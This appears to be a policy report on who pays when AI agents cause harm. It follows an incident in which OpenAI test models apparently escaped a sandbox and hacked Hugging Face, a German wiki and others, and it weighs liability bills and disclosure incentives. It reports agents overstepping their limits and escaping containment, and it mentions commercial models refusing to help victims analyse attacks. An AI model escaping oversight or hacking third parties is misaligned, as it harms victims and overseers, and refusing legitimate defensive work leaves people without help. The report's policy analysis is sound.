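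Product liability may be the least useful of these routes for an unreleased model, because it usually applies to products that a company has put on the market. OpenAI never put IM1 on the market, and it would argue that it hadn't put the test version of Sol on the market either.

Ohm recommended two changes. The first, described in LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, would amend the CFAA so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. This might have helped Hugging Face, if Congress also removed the need to prove that a person intended the access. The second would impose strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. It would probably not have helped Hugging Face, and certainly not the owner of the German wiki.

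#### The bills that followed

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called their bill the AI Agent Accountability Act. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had introduced it, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, sets out its main terms, which would amend the CFAA:

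- An operator would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would face the same liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking, and knew or should have known that its agent could hack.
- The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

OpenAI was both the operator and the developer in July. The developer clause would be easier to apply, because OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The argument would then be about whether its precautions were reasonable, and OpenAI has conceded a good deal on that. Nothing in this description limits the bill to released models. But Congress can't criminalize past conduct, so at most the bill would deter the next incident.

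Representative Lori Trahan proposed a separate measure, the CLAIM Act, a week after the hearing. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Third parties most need the help because people who never used a company's product have no contract with it and no easy way to prove what its model did.

#### The objections

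The main objection at the hearing was competition with China. Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did, and Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, described lawmakers as caught "between a rock and a hard place". Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that premise, asking why the Chinese government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

This is a better objection to a pause than to liability or a federal investigator. Hugging Face's repair bill would be tiny compared with the cost of training a model. The threat of prison for executives, which Murphy raised, could slow development more.

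The White House prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September, AI executives signed a commitment to safety values, and President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". It describes each company as responsible for developing its technology safely, but a victim cannot sue a company for breaking a moral commitment.

Developers often learn that a model can hack by testing it, so criminal penalties for those who know could discourage testing. The bill's "should have known" standard reduces this danger because a developer could not escape liability by declining to test. But it would also let prosecutors bring criminal charges over carelessness, which is harsh for conduct that nobody intended. A better law would use the "should have known" standard for compensation and require recklessness for a crime.

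### What the affected organisations received

OpenAI gave Hugging Face information and help. The two companies pooled their evidence from 20 July, and OpenAI contributed to the post-mortem that Hugging Face published a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded that OpenAI provide the agents' full records and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had not agreed to either demand when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in July. Because the computing power was for cyber defence, that demand was closer to a request for a contribution to public safety than a claim for compensation for Hugging Face's losses.

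Other victims seem to have received less. Australia's government got an apology and an offer of a briefing. The German wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, and Wikimedia did its own search. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is publicly known to have paid any affected organisation, though they could have settled privately.

California's evidence law does not let a plaintiff prove liability by using help or money that someone gave for humanitarian reasons or as part of a compromise. A developer's lawyers may fear that paying a victim looks like an admission of fault, but the developer can pay for repairs in the first week without weakening its defence much.

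### What a small organisation could obtain

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that Hugging Face needed a model running on its own machines to investigate the intrusion. A school or a volunteer-run website would probably have only commercial models, which often refuse to help with such investigations.

A small organisation would also find it hard to use the law. Volunteers lose time but have few invoices to show, and at $50 an hour they would have to lose 100 hours to reach the CFAA's $5,000 minimum loss. If the public can edit a wiki, its owner would struggle to show that an agent's edits were unauthorised access. An individual can claim up to $12,500 in California's small claims courts without a lawyer, but would still have to prove a legal violation, perhaps from another continent. The owner may not know which company to sue.

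The help a small victim can get therefore depends mostly on what the developer offers, and useful help need not be expensive. OpenAI could have given the German wiki a list of every page its agents had changed and a tool to restore the earlier versions. After a break-in, the developer could pay for a security firm chosen by the victim, so the victim does not have to trust the company whose model attacked it. The developer could also arrange supervised access to a model that does not refuse to analyse attacks. A fixed payment for lost time would avoid arguments over how many hours the victim lost.

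The developer should offer to repair the damage without asking the victim to give up the right to sue. A wiki owner facing thousands of unwanted pages would probably agree to almost any terms to have them removed, and neither side knows the full extent of the damage in the first few days. A later settlement can resolve the legal claims.

### How liability affects disclosure

OpenAI's openness helped the people who sued it. Bot Mutiny notes that the complaint takes much of its account from OpenAI's and METR's technical reports, including the hours it took agents to spread through Hugging Face's systems and the passages in which they described their conduct as wrong. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the state's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the hack. A lawyer advising another company after a similar incident might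 well therefore recommend a much shorter statement and no outside investigators.

Laws that base liability on what a company knew can also discourage it from looking for incidents or recording them. The log that staff should have kept in May and June would have been good for safety, but a plaintiff would have asked for it first. A "should have known" standard removes much of the advantage of not knowing. Strict liability removes more of it, since the victim does not need to prove what anyone knew, but the company would still gain by hiding the incident itself.

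A company that stays silent about an incident also takes legal risks. Once a lawsuit begins, a court can order the company to hand over its internal records and can penalise it for destroying them. Evidence of a cover-up would also support a claim of wilful blindness much better than anything OpenAI published in August. These risks matter only if somebody discovers the incident, because a victim that never noticed the break-in will not sue.

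One remedy is to restrict how plaintiffs can use a report. American courts already bar them from using repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not discouraged from making repairs. The federal law on critical infrastructure gives similar protection to cyber incident reports. Congress could extend this protection to a developer's prompt report of an AI incident, while still letting victims obtain the underlying logs as evidence, though this would mean more work for plaintiffs.

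Another remedy is to reduce penalties for companies that report promptly, as the US Environmental Protection Agency has long done. If a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days, the agency can waive the punitive part of the fine. It can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations that someone else revealed first.

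Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have earned leniency for the internet access of 26 May if it had reported it by 16 June, but not for the break-in at Hugging Face, which did serious harm. It would also have had a reason to report the German wiki before two researchers found it.

Leniency encourages developers to report incidents only if the ordinary penalty is large enough to worry them. A discount on California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly influence a company that spends far more than that on a single test, so lawmakers would also have to raise the penalty for concealment. The reduction should apply to fines and punitive damages but not to compensation, because a victim's repairs cost the same however quickly the developer reports.
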